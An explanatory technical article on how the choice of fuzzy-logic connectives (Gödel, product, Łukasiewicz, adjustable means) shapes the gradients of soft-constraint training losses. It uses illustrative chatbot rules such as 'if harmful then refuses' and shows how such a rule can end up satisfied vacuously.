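# How the choice of fuzzy logic connectives changes what a soft constraint enforces

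## What is a soft constraint, and where do the connectives enter?

A soft constraint is a logical rule that developers have converted into a number, so that they can train a neural network towards it or score the network's behaviour against it. For a chatbot, the rule might be "if the request is harmful, the reply refuses". In ordinary logic, this rule is either true or false of any given exchange. But a neural network learns through many small adjustments, each meant to lower a number (the loss) that measures how far its outputs are from what the developers want. A value that can only jump between false and true gives no information about which small adjustment would help. A soft constraint therefore uses a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), on which a rule can hold partly. Developers then have to translate the words "not", "and", "or", "if-then" and "for all" into arithmetic, which they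 can do in several ways. These translations agree when every statement is exactly true or exactly false, but they differ for the values in between, where a network in training nearly always is.

The arithmetic comes from fuzzy logic, which treats truth as a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, the field grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's theory of fuzzy sets (1965), and Petr Hájek's 1998 monograph established it as a branch of mathematical logic. It usually deals with vague statements such as "Petr is young". In fuzzy logic, the truth value of a compound statement depends only on the truth values of its parts. A truth value is therefore not by itself a probability, because the probability of "A and B" also depends on how A and B are related. The encyclopedia's earlier entry, *Fuzzy Logic* (2002), explains this difference.

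Two systems in particular turned fuzzy logic into a training loss. In *Semantic-based regularization for learning and inference*, Diligenti, Gori and Saccà (2017) translated rules of first-order logic (logic with "for all" and "there exists") into constraints used alongside the usual training objective. Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, take a similar approach, and Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) give the full formalism in *Logic Tensor Networks*. The method is still in use, and *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies it to processes such as handling loan applications. *LTNtorch* (2024), a software library for building these networks, lets users choose among product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz versions of the connectives.

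### From a sentence to a loss

The full chatbot rule is "for all exchanges x, if harmful(x) then refuses(x)." "Harmful" and "refuses" are predicates, statements about an input or output whose truth a model estimates. *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* (Marra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019) describes converting such a rule from the inside out. First, the data for one exchange replace the variable x. Each predicate then becomes the output of a network that reads those data, the connective combines the outputs, and "for all" aggregates the results over the exchanges.

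Suppose that for one exchange the network outputs 0.9 for "the request is harmful" and 0.3 for "the reply refuses" (the numbers for this rule are illustrative). These are the truth values of the antecedent, or "if" part, and the consequent, or "then" part, written a and c below. One common formula for "if-then", 1 − a + ac, gives the rule a value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37. The rule scores 0.92 both for a harmless request that gets an answer (a = 0.1, c = 0.2) and for a harmful request that gets a refusal (a = 0.8, c = 0.9). The harmless exchange scores high even though the reply doesn't refuse, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

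An aggregator now has to turn 0.37, 0.92 and 0.92 into a single value. In fuzzy logic proper, "for all" over a finite set means the minimum, here 0.37. Diligenti and colleagues used the average instead, which gives 0.74. Marra and colleagues object that averaging "has no direct justification inside a logic theory". Badreddine and colleagues use an adjustable formula for n cases with values x₁ to xₙ:

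1 − ( (1/n) · Σ (1 − xᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the average, and as p grows it approaches the minimum. With p = 2 the three exchanges get 0.63. In practice, "all" covers only the cases in the current batch, because networks train on small samples of the data. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) point out in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* that the same rule then has a different truth value from one batch to the next.

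The last step turns the truth value into a loss, most simply by subtracting it from 1, and adds it to the ordinary training loss:

L(θ) = L_data(θ) + w · Σₖ (1 − truth value of rule k)

Here θ is the network's adjustable parameters, L_data is the ordinary loss (for instance, the penalty for misclassifying labelled examples), and w is a weight that the developers choose. A system with many rules can give each its own weight. In experiments by van Krieken and colleagues on images of handwritten digits, only 1% of the images had labels, and these supplied L_data. The second term, built from rules such as "if x and y are both zeros, they are the same digit", supplied a training signal on the other 99%.

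Their main comparison used a weight w of 1 for most families of operators and 10 for the product family. A larger w gives the rule more influence relative to the data. The operators determine which predicate the rule pushes on hardest, and w cannot change this because it multiplies every push by the same factor.

### The formulas

"And" becomes a t-norm, a function T(a, b) on truth values with four properties. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the result, and neither does their grouping. Raising an input never lowers the result, and T(a, 1) = a, so adding something completely true changes nothing. Minimum, multiplication and the Łukasiewicz formula max(0, a + b − 1) are all t-norms, and every other continuous t-norm can be built from these three.

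The other connectives follow from the t-norm and a negation, normally 1 − x. "Or" becomes the dual t-conorm, S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b), since "a or b" means that a and b are not both false. When T is multiplication, this gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab.

"If-then" has two translations. An S-implication translates "if a then c" as "not a, or c" and computes S(1 − a, c). An R-implication gives the largest number b for which T(a, b) ≤ c. When T is multiplication, b is c/a if a is greater than c and 1 otherwise. Logicians have tended to favour the R-implication, and the 2002 encyclopedia entry calls the S-implication "straightforward but logically less interesting". The two translations are the same in the Łukasiewicz family.

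| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| a and b (t-norm) | min(a, b) | a·b | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| a or b (t-conorm) | max(a, b) | a + b − a·b | min(1, a + b) |
| if a then c (S-implication) | max(1 − a, c), "Kleene-Dienes" | 1 − a + a·c, "Reichenbach" | min(1, 1 − a + c) |
| if a then c (R-implication) | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a, "Goguen" | min(1, 1 − a + c) |
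| for all (n cases) | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | x₁·x₂·…·xₙ | max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) |
| there exists (n cases) | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 1 − (1 − x₁)·…·(1 − xₙ) | min(1, x₁ + … + xₙ) |

Some papers call max(1 − a, c) the Gödel implication, while others keep that name for the Gödel R-implication. Papers also define negation differently. Mathematical fuzzy logic usually defines "not x" as "if x then false", using the R-implication. In the Gödel and product families, this gives 1 when x is exactly 0 and 0 otherwise, so "not harmful" would be completely false of a request with a harmfulness of 0.01. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) follow this convention in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, their computer-checked account of these logics. Van Krieken and colleagues and Badreddine and colleagues use 1 − x, as the table does. For training, 1 − x is the only sensible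 choice, because the other negation is flat everywhere except for a jump at x = 0.

The three columns agree when every input is 0 or 1. For "and", the property T(a, 1) = a gives T(1, 1) = 1 and T(0, 1) = 0. T(1, 0) is then 0 by symmetry, and T(0, 0) is 0 because it cannot be larger than T(0, 1). The columns also agree on "or" because it is defined from "and". For "if-then", all the formulas give 0 when a = 1 and c = 0, the only case where it should be false, and 1 when a = 0 or c = 1.

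At a truth value of 0.5, the families mostly disagree. If a and b are both 0.5, then "a and b" is 0.5 in the Gödel family, 0.25 in the product family and 0 in the Łukasiewicz family, while "a or b" is 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If a and c are both 0.5, "if a then c" is 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with the S-implications, in the same order, and 1 with every R-implication. Networks usually produce their truth values with a sigmoid or softmax, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so training can approach the values where the families all agree but not reach them. The survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) accordingly describes the move to fuzzy logic as altering the semantics of the original rule.

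Researchers disagree about how freely a developer should be able to combine the rows. Marra and colleagues regard most translations as a collection of heuristics and propose deriving everything from one function, a generator g(x), which works like a penalty for falling short of 1. The penalty for "a and b" is the sum of the penalties for a and for b, capped at g(0). If g(x) = −log x, the sum is −log(ab), and the t-norm is multiplication. If g(x) = 1 − x, the sum is 2 − a − b, capped at 1, which gives the Łukasiewicz t-norm.

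The generator also determines the loss. With −log x, fitting a labelled example means minimising cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The Gödel minimum has no such generator. Badreddine and colleagues are less strict and combine the product connectives with the adjustable mean for "for all", although that mean is not the product family's own aggregator.

### What a gradient is

Training uses gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in each predicate's value. The exchange with a = 0.9 and c = 0.3 scores 0.37 under 1 − a + ac. Raising "the reply refuses" from 0.3 to 0.31 raises the score by 0.009, to 0.379, so the gradient for that predicate is 0.9. Lowering "the request is harmful" from 0.9 to 0.89 raises the score by 0.007, to 0.377, so the gradient there is −0.7, which is negative because the score rises when the predicate falls. Training on this rule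 would therefore raise the estimate that the reply refuses and, almost as strongly, lower the estimate that the request is harmful. Badreddine and colleagues allow developers to fix some predicates in advance and learn others, and if the harm classifier were fixed, its estimate would not change.

In a more complex example by van Krieken and colleagues, the rule is that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest, and the picture shows two objects. The network gives 0.9 to "object 1 is a chair", 0.95 to "object 2 is part of object 1", 0.5 to "object 2 is a cushion" and 0.1 to "object 2 is an armrest". With product operators throughout, the rule has a truth value of 0.61. The largest gradient, 0.77, is for "object 2 is a cushion", and raising that value is the correction a person would probably make. The gradient is 0.43 for "object 2 is an armrest" and −0.43 for "object 1 is a chair".

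There is also a gradient of −0.50 on "object 1 is part of itself", although the network already gives that a value of 0.001. If a sigmoid produced the estimate p, most of this gradient would be lost in backpropagation, which multiplies it by p(1 − p), about 0.001 here and 0.25 for the cushion. This factor is the same for any choice of connectives. The connectives do control the gradients on the predicates, which would have been quite different with another column of the table.

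### Three senses of "enforce"

Asking which connective enforces a rule better combines three separate questions, and a connective can do well on one and badly on another.

The choice of implication formula affects which states count as fully satisfying the rule. The Kleene-Dienes and Reichenbach formulas reach 1 only if a = 0 or c = 1. The Łukasiewicz formula and all the R-implications reach 1 whenever c is at least a. Under these, a harmfulness of 0.5 with a refusal value of 0.5 fully satisfies the rule, leaving nothing to correct. Outside the fuzzy family, the values that represent "true" also change. Affeldt and colleagues also cover two such logics. In the original form of DL2, a logic designed for machine learning, 0 means true and larger numbers mean worse violations. In a logic derived from Signal Temporal Logic (a language for requirements on signals over time), every positive number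 counts as true.

The choice of connective also affects which predicates training moves, and in which direction. Kleene-Dienes and Reichenbach are fully satisfied by the same states. For the exchange with harmfulness at 0.9 and refusal at 0.3, Kleene-Dienes computes max(0.1, 0.3), so a small change to the harmfulness estimate has no effect and training adjusts only the refusal predicate. Reichenbach adjusts both. Two developers who agree on what counts as full compliance could therefore still train different behaviour.

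Operators can also differ in how they rank states that only partly satisfy the rule. Compare an exchange at a = 0.9 and c = 0.3 with one at a = 0.75 and c = 0.2, where the request is less clearly harmful and the reply is less of a refusal. Reichenbach scores them 0.37 and 0.40, and Łukasiewicz 0.40 and 0.45, so both place the second exchange closer to satisfying the rule. Kleene-Dienes gives 0.30 and 0.25, Goguen 0.33 and 0.27, and the Gödel R-implication 0.30 and 0.20, so these three place the first exchange closer. If a monitor sends the worse of the two exchanges to a human reviewer, the formula determines which one it sends, even with the same rule and the same network outputs.

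## Which predicates does an "and", an "or" or a "for all" push on?

Many rules ask for several things at once. Suppose that a reply must be accurate, polite, on topic and backed by a source, and that a network gives these four predicates truth values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 (the replies in this section are illustrative). A human editor would ask for a source. Whether training makes the same correction depends on the gradients, or partial derivatives, of the "and". For two inputs, the derivatives with respect to a are:

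| | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if a < b, 0 if a > b | 1 if a > b, 0 if a < b |
| Product | b | 1 − b |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if a + b > 1, 0 if a + b < 1 | 1 if a + b < 1, 0 if a + b > 1 |

These derivatives follow from the formulas. The minimum equals a when a is the smaller input, and otherwise equals b, which doesn't depend on a. As a function of a, the product a·b is a line with slope b, and a + b − ab is a line with slope 1 − b. The Łukasiewicz "and" stays at 0 until a + b passes 1, then rises one for one with a. The Łukasiewicz "or" rises one for one with a until it reaches 1, then stays there. Swapping a and b gives the derivatives with respect to b.

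### One reply, four requirements

The Gödel "and" returns the lowest of the four values, 0.2. The source predicate has a gradient of 1 and the other three have none, so the rule pushes only on the source until its value reaches the next lowest. An operator that sends a gradient to at most one of its inputs is called single-passing. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that any combination of single-passing operators is also single-passing, so a rule built entirely from Gödel operators pushes on at most one predicate at a time, however many it mentions. But the gradient keeps a size of 1 through every connective it passes, so it is as large in a long rule as in a short one.

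With the product "and", the reply scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.146. The gradient for each predicate is the product of the other three values, which is 0.729 for the source and 0.162 for each of the others. Training therefore pushes on all four predicates, but 4.5 times as hard on the source as on each of the others.

The product pushes less on replies with more faults. Suppose politeness fails as well as the source, and both have a value of 0.1. The score drops to 0.0081. Each failing predicate now has a gradient of only 0.081, because the other failing value multiplies it, and the two good predicates have gradients of 0.009. The missing source gets a ninth of the push it got when it was the only fault. Van Krieken and colleagues call this "not a sensible learning strategy", since the push is weakest when the conjunction is furthest from true.

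The Łukasiewicz "and" adds the four values and subtracts 3. The result here is −0.1, which the formula replaces with 0, so no predicate gets any gradient. The score is above 0 only when the values' distances from 1 add up to less than 1. Here those distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which add up to 1.1. If the source value were 0.4, the score would be 0.1 and all four predicates would have a gradient of 1. Training would then push accuracy, already at 0.9, as hard as the source value at 0.4.

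A developer can end up using the Łukasiewicz "and" without having chosen it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) builds on a method that encodes rules as matrices. It shows that the matrix operation for checking whether all of a rule's conditions hold is equivalent to the Łukasiewicz "and".

### From one reply to a batch

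"For all" is an "and" over cases, so the same patterns return on a larger scale.

With the minimum, a batch of 100 replies produces a gradient for the worst reply only, so the computation used to score the other 99 is wasted. The worst reply may also be the wrong one to correct. Van Krieken and colleagues take the rule "all ravens are black" and imagine a raven covered in red paint. If the network correctly reports a red raven, that case has the lowest truth value in the batch, and the minimum applies the entire gradient to changing a correct answer.

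The Łukasiewicz "for all" has a nonzero gradient only when the average truth value is above (n − 1)/n, which is 0.99 for 100 cases. This requires the amounts by which the n truth values fall short of 1 to add up to less than 1. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the points meeting this condition make up 1/n! of the input space. These points fill one corner of an n-dimensional cube. For two cases the corner is a triangle covering half of a square, and for three it is a pyramid filling a sixth of a cube. The share is about 4% for four cases and about one in 3.6 million for ten.

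That fraction is calculated as if every combination of truth values were equally likely, which is not true of a network's outputs. Ten cases at 0.95 have a total shortfall of only 0.5, so all of them get a gradient. The Łukasiewicz "for all" can therefore improve a network that already almost obeys the rule, but it cannot begin to train an untrained one, because when every case is near 0.5, the gradient is zero for any batch of more than two cases.

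The product's gradient never reaches zero, but it can become uselessly small. If 100 cases all have a truth value of 0.9, the gradient for each is about 0.00003. With a thousand such cases, the product is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero.

The usual fix is to maximise the logarithm of the product, which rises whenever the product does. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, log x₁ + … + log xₙ, so the gradient for a case with truth value x is 1/x, regardless of the other cases. The gradient is about 1.1 for a truth value of 0.9, 5 for 0.2 and 10 for 0.1.

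Taking the logarithm divides every gradient by the score, so it doesn't change the balance between predicates. For the reply with the missing source, the larger gradient, 5, is still 4.5 times the smaller one, 1.1. The division acts like a weight on the rule that grows as the score falls, unlike the fixed weight w that developers set in advance. For the reply with two faults, it raises the gradient on each failing predicate from 0.081 to 10.

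A gradient of 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0, but when a sigmoid produces x, multiplying by the sigmoid's derivative, x(1 − x), reduces the gradient to 1 − x. The rest of the network therefore receives a gradient equal to the shortfall from 1, which is 0.8 for the missing source and 0.1 for each of the other qualities. The logarithm ranges from minus infinity to 0, so its output is no longer a truth value that another connective could use. This method therefore works only when the "for all" is the outermost operator in a rule.

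### Means between the average and the minimum

The adjustable mean that Badreddine and colleagues use for "for all" also avoids the flat region. Van Krieken and colleagues derive it from the Yager t-norms, a family with an exponent p that gives the Łukasiewicz "and" at p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p grows. The Yager "for all" is flat wherever its score is cut off at 0. With p = 2 and ten cases, only about 0.25% of the input space has a nonzero gradient. Removing the cutoff and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1 gives the mean.

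If sᵢ is the shortfall of case i and M is the shortfall of the whole score, the gradient for that case is:

(1/n) · (sᵢ / M)^(p − 1)

A case that falls short by more than M gets more than an equal share of the push when p is above 1. For the four values 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, this gives:

| Exponent p | Score | Gradient on the 0.2 | Gradient on each 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.725 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
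| 2 | 0.591 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.365 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

At p = 1, training pushes equally on the missing source and the other three qualities. At p = 6, it pushes almost entirely on the missing source, and a painted raven would likewise get nearly the whole push. A low p therefore suits rules with legitimate exceptions, and a high p suits rules where the worst case matters most.

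### The penalty matters as well as the connective

Marra and colleagues' generators help to explain why the product avoids the flat region and the Łukasiewicz "and" does not. With a generator g, the penalties for the parts of a conjunction add up until they reach a cap, g(0). The product's generator, −log x, is infinite at x = 0, so the penalty is never capped. The Łukasiewicz generator, 1 − x, equals 1 at x = 0, so once the shortfalls add up to 1, further violations add no penalty.

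The minimum has no generator because min(x, x) = x. If it had a generator g, the penalty for "x and x" would have to equal both g(x) and the capped sum g(x) + g(x), which is impossible for any x strictly between 0 and 1.

When Marra and colleagues use the generator as the loss for a whole rule, the product gives cross-entropy with every case labelled "true". Łukasiewicz gives min(1, Σ(1 − xᵢ)), which is still capped and so still has the flat region. Removing the cap leaves the sum of the shortfalls, a linear penalty that pushes equally hard on every case, however poorly the batch satisfies the rule. The reply with the missing source then has a loss of 1.1 instead of 1, and all four of its predicates get a push of the same size.

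The name of the connective therefore isn't enough to determine what training does. Two developers could both report using the product "and", with one using 1 minus the product as the loss and the other using the negative logarithm of the product. On the reply with two faults, their gradients would differ by a factor of more than 100.

One family of generators, named after Schweizer and Sklar, makes the penalty adjustable:

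g(x) = (1 − x^λ) / λ

At λ = 1 this is the Łukasiewicz penalty, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes −log x. Its slope has size x^(λ − 1), so a predicate at 0.2 gets a push of 25 at λ = −1, 5 at λ = 0, 1 at λ = 1 and 0.45 at λ = 1.5. When Marra and colleagues trained networks to sort scientific papers by topic, the versions with λ at or below 0 learned faster, which they attribute to the heavier penalties on badly violated cases. The milder penalties did better when labels were scarce and training relied mostly on the rule that a paper shares its topic with the papers it cites. This rule has many exceptions, and a steep penalty pushes the network hard to make them fit the rule.

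### The case for Łukasiewicz

The main attraction of the Łukasiewicz family, despite its large flat regions, is convexity. A loss is convex if a straight line segment joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a second-best solution.

*On a Convex Logic Fragment for Learning and Reasoning* (Giannini, Diligenti and colleagues, 2018) identifies exactly which Łukasiewicz formulas give a convex loss. The "or", min(1, a + b), and "if a then c", which is "not a, or c", both give one, but the Łukasiewicz "and" does not. Its loss is 1 when both inputs are 0, and 0 when both are 1. A convex loss would therefore be at most 0.5 when both inputs are 0.5, but this one is still 1.

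The minimum, which is the Gödel "and", passes the test, and Łukasiewicz logic can define it as a second, weaker "and". The convex recipe therefore combines the Łukasiewicz "or" with the Gödel "and". The Łukasiewicz "and" can stay in the "if" part of a rule, because "if a and b, then c" is the same as "not a, or not b, or c", which joins its parts only with "or".

*Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) describes Probabilistic Soft Logic, a programming language for weighted rules about linked data, such as who trusts whom in a social network. Each logical rule is an "or" of predicates and negated predicates, and its penalty is its distance from being fully true. For "if a then c" the penalty is max(0, a − c), which is 0.6 when a = 0.9 and c = 0.3. The program then looks for the truth values that minimize the weighted sum of the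 penalties. This sum acts as an "and" between the rules. It is the linear Łukasiewicz penalty without the cap, so each violated rule keeps pushing on its predicates even when many rules are violated at once.

Because the problem is convex, the program can solve it for large networks of data. The corresponding problem with only true and false is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient way to solve it in general. Bach and colleagues prove that their fuzzy problem is identical to a known approximation of the true-or-false one. If each predicate with fuzzy value y is then made true with probability y/2 + 1/4, the expected total weight of the satisfied rules is guaranteed to be at least three quarters of the best possible total. The Łukasiewicz values are therefore useful for finding true-or-false answers, even to someone with no interest in degrees of truth.

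The choice of penalty also matters when rules conflict. Suppose a rule with weight 3 pushes a predicate toward false and a rule with weight 1 pushes it toward true. With linear penalties, the heavier rule alone determines the value, and the predicate gets 0. With squared penalties, which Bach and colleagues also allow, the predicate settles at 0.25, a compromise between the two rules.

The convexity argument does not carry over very far to neural networks. In Probabilistic Soft Logic, the unknowns are the truth values. In a deep network, the unknowns are the parameters, and the truth values depend on them nonlinearly, so a loss that is convex in the truth values is generally not convex in the parameters. Giannini and colleagues apply their result to kernel machines, an older kind of classifier for which the loss remains convex, and to labelling linked items jointly.

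### Which part of an "or" does training raise?

An "and" is fully true only when every part is 1, so the choice of operator family can change the order and speed of the corrections but not their target. An "or" can become true in several ways, and the choice of operator affects which one training finds.

Suppose a reply to someone in distress should give a helpline number or suggest seeing a doctor, and these predicates have truth values of 0.6 and 0.3. The Gödel "or" raises only the helpline predicate, because its value is higher. The product "or" raises both but favours the helpline, with gradients of 0.7 for the helpline and 0.4 for the doctor. It pushes hardest when both predicates are false. If both values are 0.1, each gradient is 0.9, compared with 0.1 under the product "and". This is why van Krieken and colleagues find the product convincing as an "or" but criticise it as an "and".

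The Łukasiewicz "or" pushes both predicates up equally and stops when their values add up to 1. If they rise by the same amount, this happens at 0.65 and 0.35, where the rule counts as completely true although the network is sure of neither. The effect is more extreme for "there exists", where "at least one of these replies gives a helpline number" counts as completely true if the network gives each of ten replies a value of only 0.1.

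The adjustable mean has the opposite fault. Its version of "there exists" is ((1/n) · Σ xᵢᵖ)^(1/p), which reaches 1 only if every case does. With p = 2, one completely true case and nine completely false ones give a score of 0.32. At p = 1, this formula and the one for "for all" are the same average, so "some" and "all" have the same effect in training.

Training may need to lower an "and" that stands under a negation or in the "if" part of a rule. How each logic divides this downward push between the parts mirrors how its "or" divides an upward push. With parts at 0.9 and 0.2, Gödel lowers only the 0.2. The product pushes the 0.2 down 4.5 times as hard as the 0.9, and Łukasiewicz lowers both equally because they add up to more than 1.

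With the Gödel connectives, a tiny change in a predicate's value can reverse the direction in which training pushes it. Take the rule "the reply complies and adds a warning, or it does not comply and explains why", with both the warning and the explanation at 0.9. If "complies" is at 0.501, the first option has a value of 0.501 and the second 0.499, so training raises "complies" with a gradient of 1. At 0.499, training lowers "complies" with a gradient of -1. The product connectives also change direction at 0.5, but their gradient there is close to zero (about 0.002 at 0.501), so a small error in the estimate of "complies" has little effect.

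Under Łukasiewicz logic, the values of the two options add up to the warning value plus the explanation value minus 1, and "complies" cancels out. Training raises the warning and explanation values to 1 and then stops. So a reply that half complies, with both a warning and an explanation for refusing, fully satisfies the rule.

Van Krieken and colleagues tested a rule of the form "(a and b) or (not a and c)" from random starting values. Gödel operators fully satisfied it from every start, and Łukasiewicz operators did so from 83.5% of starts. The difference arises because both Łukasiewicz "ands" are flat when a + b is below 1 and c is below a, which is true of exactly one sixth of all starting points. On the similar rule "(a or b) and (not a or c)", Gödel operators succeeded from 88.8% of starts. Starting from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, for example, training raises a above 0.5, then lowers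 it below 0.5, and repeats this indefinitely.

### Why no "and" has every desirable property

If all four qualities of a reply score 0.5 and one improves to 0.7, the minimum is still 0.5. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They were studying robots that learn by trial and error, and such a robot has no reason to keep a useful change if its score doesn't reflect partial progress. They define shadow-lifting as the property that, when all parts of a conjunction are equal and nonzero, the score has a positive derivative with respect to each part. Affeldt and colleagues note that every logic with a minimum or maximum as its "and" lacks shadow-lifting.

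Two other properties are desirable. An "and" is idempotent if "x and x" is just x, so a reply with every quality at 0.9 scores 0.9. Under the product, the same reply scores 0.66 with four qualities and 0.35 with ten, which makes scores from lists of different lengths hard to compare. An "and" is associative if grouping makes no difference, so a developer can split a long checklist into shorter ones without changing the result.

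No "and" can be associative and idempotent and also score higher whenever one part improves. The proof adapts an example by Varnai and Dimarogonas, using one conjunction of the values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 and another of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Associativity allows the equal values to be combined first, and idempotence reduces each pair to a single value. Both conjunctions therefore become "0.5 and 0.6" and have the same score, although the second should score higher because its middle value is higher.

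Strictly, shadow-lifting concerns only points where all parts are equal, so the argument needs a small step ε instead of the jump from 0.5 to 0.6. If three parts start at 0.5, idempotence means raising all three by ε raises the score by ε. A smooth "and" that treats its parts alike must therefore have a slope of 1/3 for each part. Raising one part adds about ε/3 to the score and raising two adds about 2ε/3, so the two scores can't be equal.

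*T-norms* are associative by definition, which leaves them a choice between the other two properties. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) and Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, compare the families on such properties:

| "And" | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
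| Product | no | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Adjustable mean | yes | no | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | no | yes |

The Łukasiewicz "and" gives up both idempotence and shadow-lifting, although it needed to give up only one. Its score responds to every part when the shortfalls are small, but it is flat at low values, where shadow-lifting must also hold. The logic that Flinkow and colleagues propose gives up idempotence, as the product does.

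Because averaging is not associative, grouping the same requirements differently changes both the result and the gradients. The plain average of the four qualities is 0.725. If a developer first averages accuracy, politeness and relevance into a single "quality" score of 0.9 and then averages that with the source, the result is 0.55, and the gradient on the source doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

Varnai and Dimarogonas accept this drawback and construct an "and" that is a weighted average favouring the lowest parts. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two regions, with 25 runs for each setting. The robot learned to satisfy the task 20–25% faster than with the minimum. But when it had no extra guidance towards the regions, it found a workable route in only 60% of the runs, against 84% with the minimum. The figure was 48% with an older score that also has shadow-lifting.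 Rewarding all partial progress sped up learning, but it also made the robot more likely to settle on a route it could not physically complete.

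## How can an if-then rule be satisfied without the consequent becoming true?

Because "if a then c" amounts to "not a, or c", training can repair a violation of the chatbot rule in two ways. It can raise the truth value of the consequent until the chatbot refuses, or lower that of the antecedent until the network no longer rates the request as harmful. In the second case the rule holds vacuously, whether or not the chatbot refuses.

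Raising the consequent corresponds to modus ponens, the inference from "the request is harmful" to "the reply must refuse". Lowering the antecedent corresponds to modus tollens, the inference from "the reply does not refuse" to "the request can't be harmful". Both inferences are valid, and lowering the antecedent is sometimes the repair a person would choose. If a reliable assistant answered a question about household bleach, the harm estimate was probably too high. But when the request really is harmful, lowering the antecedent trains the network to underestimate harm. The "if-then" formula uses only the numbers a and c, so it can't distinguish a harmful request from an overestimate of harm.

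### One violated rule, five corrections

How a formula divides the push between the two repairs depends on its derivatives:

| | Gradient on c | Gradient on a |
|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 1 if a + c > 1, otherwise 0 | −1 if a + c < 1, otherwise 0 |
| Reichenbach | a | −(1 − c) |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | −1 if a > c, otherwise 0 |
| Gödel R-implication | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 0 |
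| Goguen | 1/a if a > c, otherwise 0 | −c/a² if a > c, otherwise 0 |

Suppose the network gives "harmful" a value of 0.6 and "refuses" a value of 0.3. The chatbot figures in this section are illustrative. The last column of the table below shows where the two values end up if training can move them directly, in small steps proportional to the gradients.

| | Truth value | Gradient on "refuses" | Gradient on "harmful" | Final "harmful" and "refuses" |
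|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.4 | 0 | −1 | 0 and 0.3 |
| Reichenbach | 0.58 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0 and 0.64 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.7 | 1 | −1 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| Gödel R-implication | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Goguen | 0.5 | 1.67 | −0.83 | 0.47 and 0.47 |

All five implications end with the rule completely true, but none raises "refuses" above 0.64. Kleene-Dienes leaves "refuses" unchanged. Łukasiewicz and the two R-implications stop changing the truth values once the antecedent and consequent are equal.

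Reichenbach raises the refusal, c, for a while, but the harm estimate, a, reaches 0 before c reaches 1. During training, a falls at the rate 1 − c, and 1 − c falls at the rate a, so the difference (1 − c)² − a² stays at its starting value, 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. When a reaches 0, (1 − c)² is therefore 0.13, which puts c at 0.64. Since c rises at the rate a, it stops rising at that point.

A different starting point can reverse this outcome. With Kleene-Dienes and Reichenbach, the consequent goes to 1 if a + c starts above 1, and the antecedent goes to 0 if the sum starts below 1. Van Krieken and colleagues give an example with the rule "all ravens are black". A network that starts with 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" could finish with 1 for "black", even though the value for "raven", which drove that increase, has fallen to about 0.3.

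Van Krieken and colleagues also prove that no S-implication can favour raising the consequent over lowering the antecedent in general. Every S-implication gives "if a then c" and "if not c, then not a" the same truth value, so replacing a with 1 − c and c with 1 − a swaps the strengths of the two pushes. Any preference for one repair in one part of the range therefore comes with an equal preference for the other repair elsewhere. Where a + c is exactly 1, the Reichenbach implication pushes equally towards both repairs. They call this the "distrust" option, because it treats both of the network's judgements as wrong, and find it of little use.

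### Most cases have nothing to do with the rule

When c is 0, every S-implication reduces to 1 − a, which has a slope of −1 everywhere, including at a = 0. So when a harmless request gets an ordinary answer and both values are 0, the rule is completely true, but the Reichenbach gradient on "harmful" is still −1. This is larger in magnitude than the −0.7 gradient on the exchange that violates the rule.

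A single downward push on "harmful" from a harmless exchange does no damage, because the estimate can't fall below 0, but many such pushes together are a problem. Suppose a batch of 1,000 exchanges has 990 harmless ones, with estimates of a = 0.05 for "harmful" and c = 0.02 for "refuses", and 10 that violate the rule, with a = 0.6 and c = 0.3. The downward pushes on "harmful" total about 970 from the harmless exchanges and 7 from the violations. After backpropagation through a sigmoid, those totals shrink to 46 and 1.7, while the upward pushes on "refuses" total only about 2 for the whole batch.

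The network is right to lower its harm estimate for the 990 harmless requests. But it uses the same parameters for every request, so this tends to lower its estimate for the other 10 as well.

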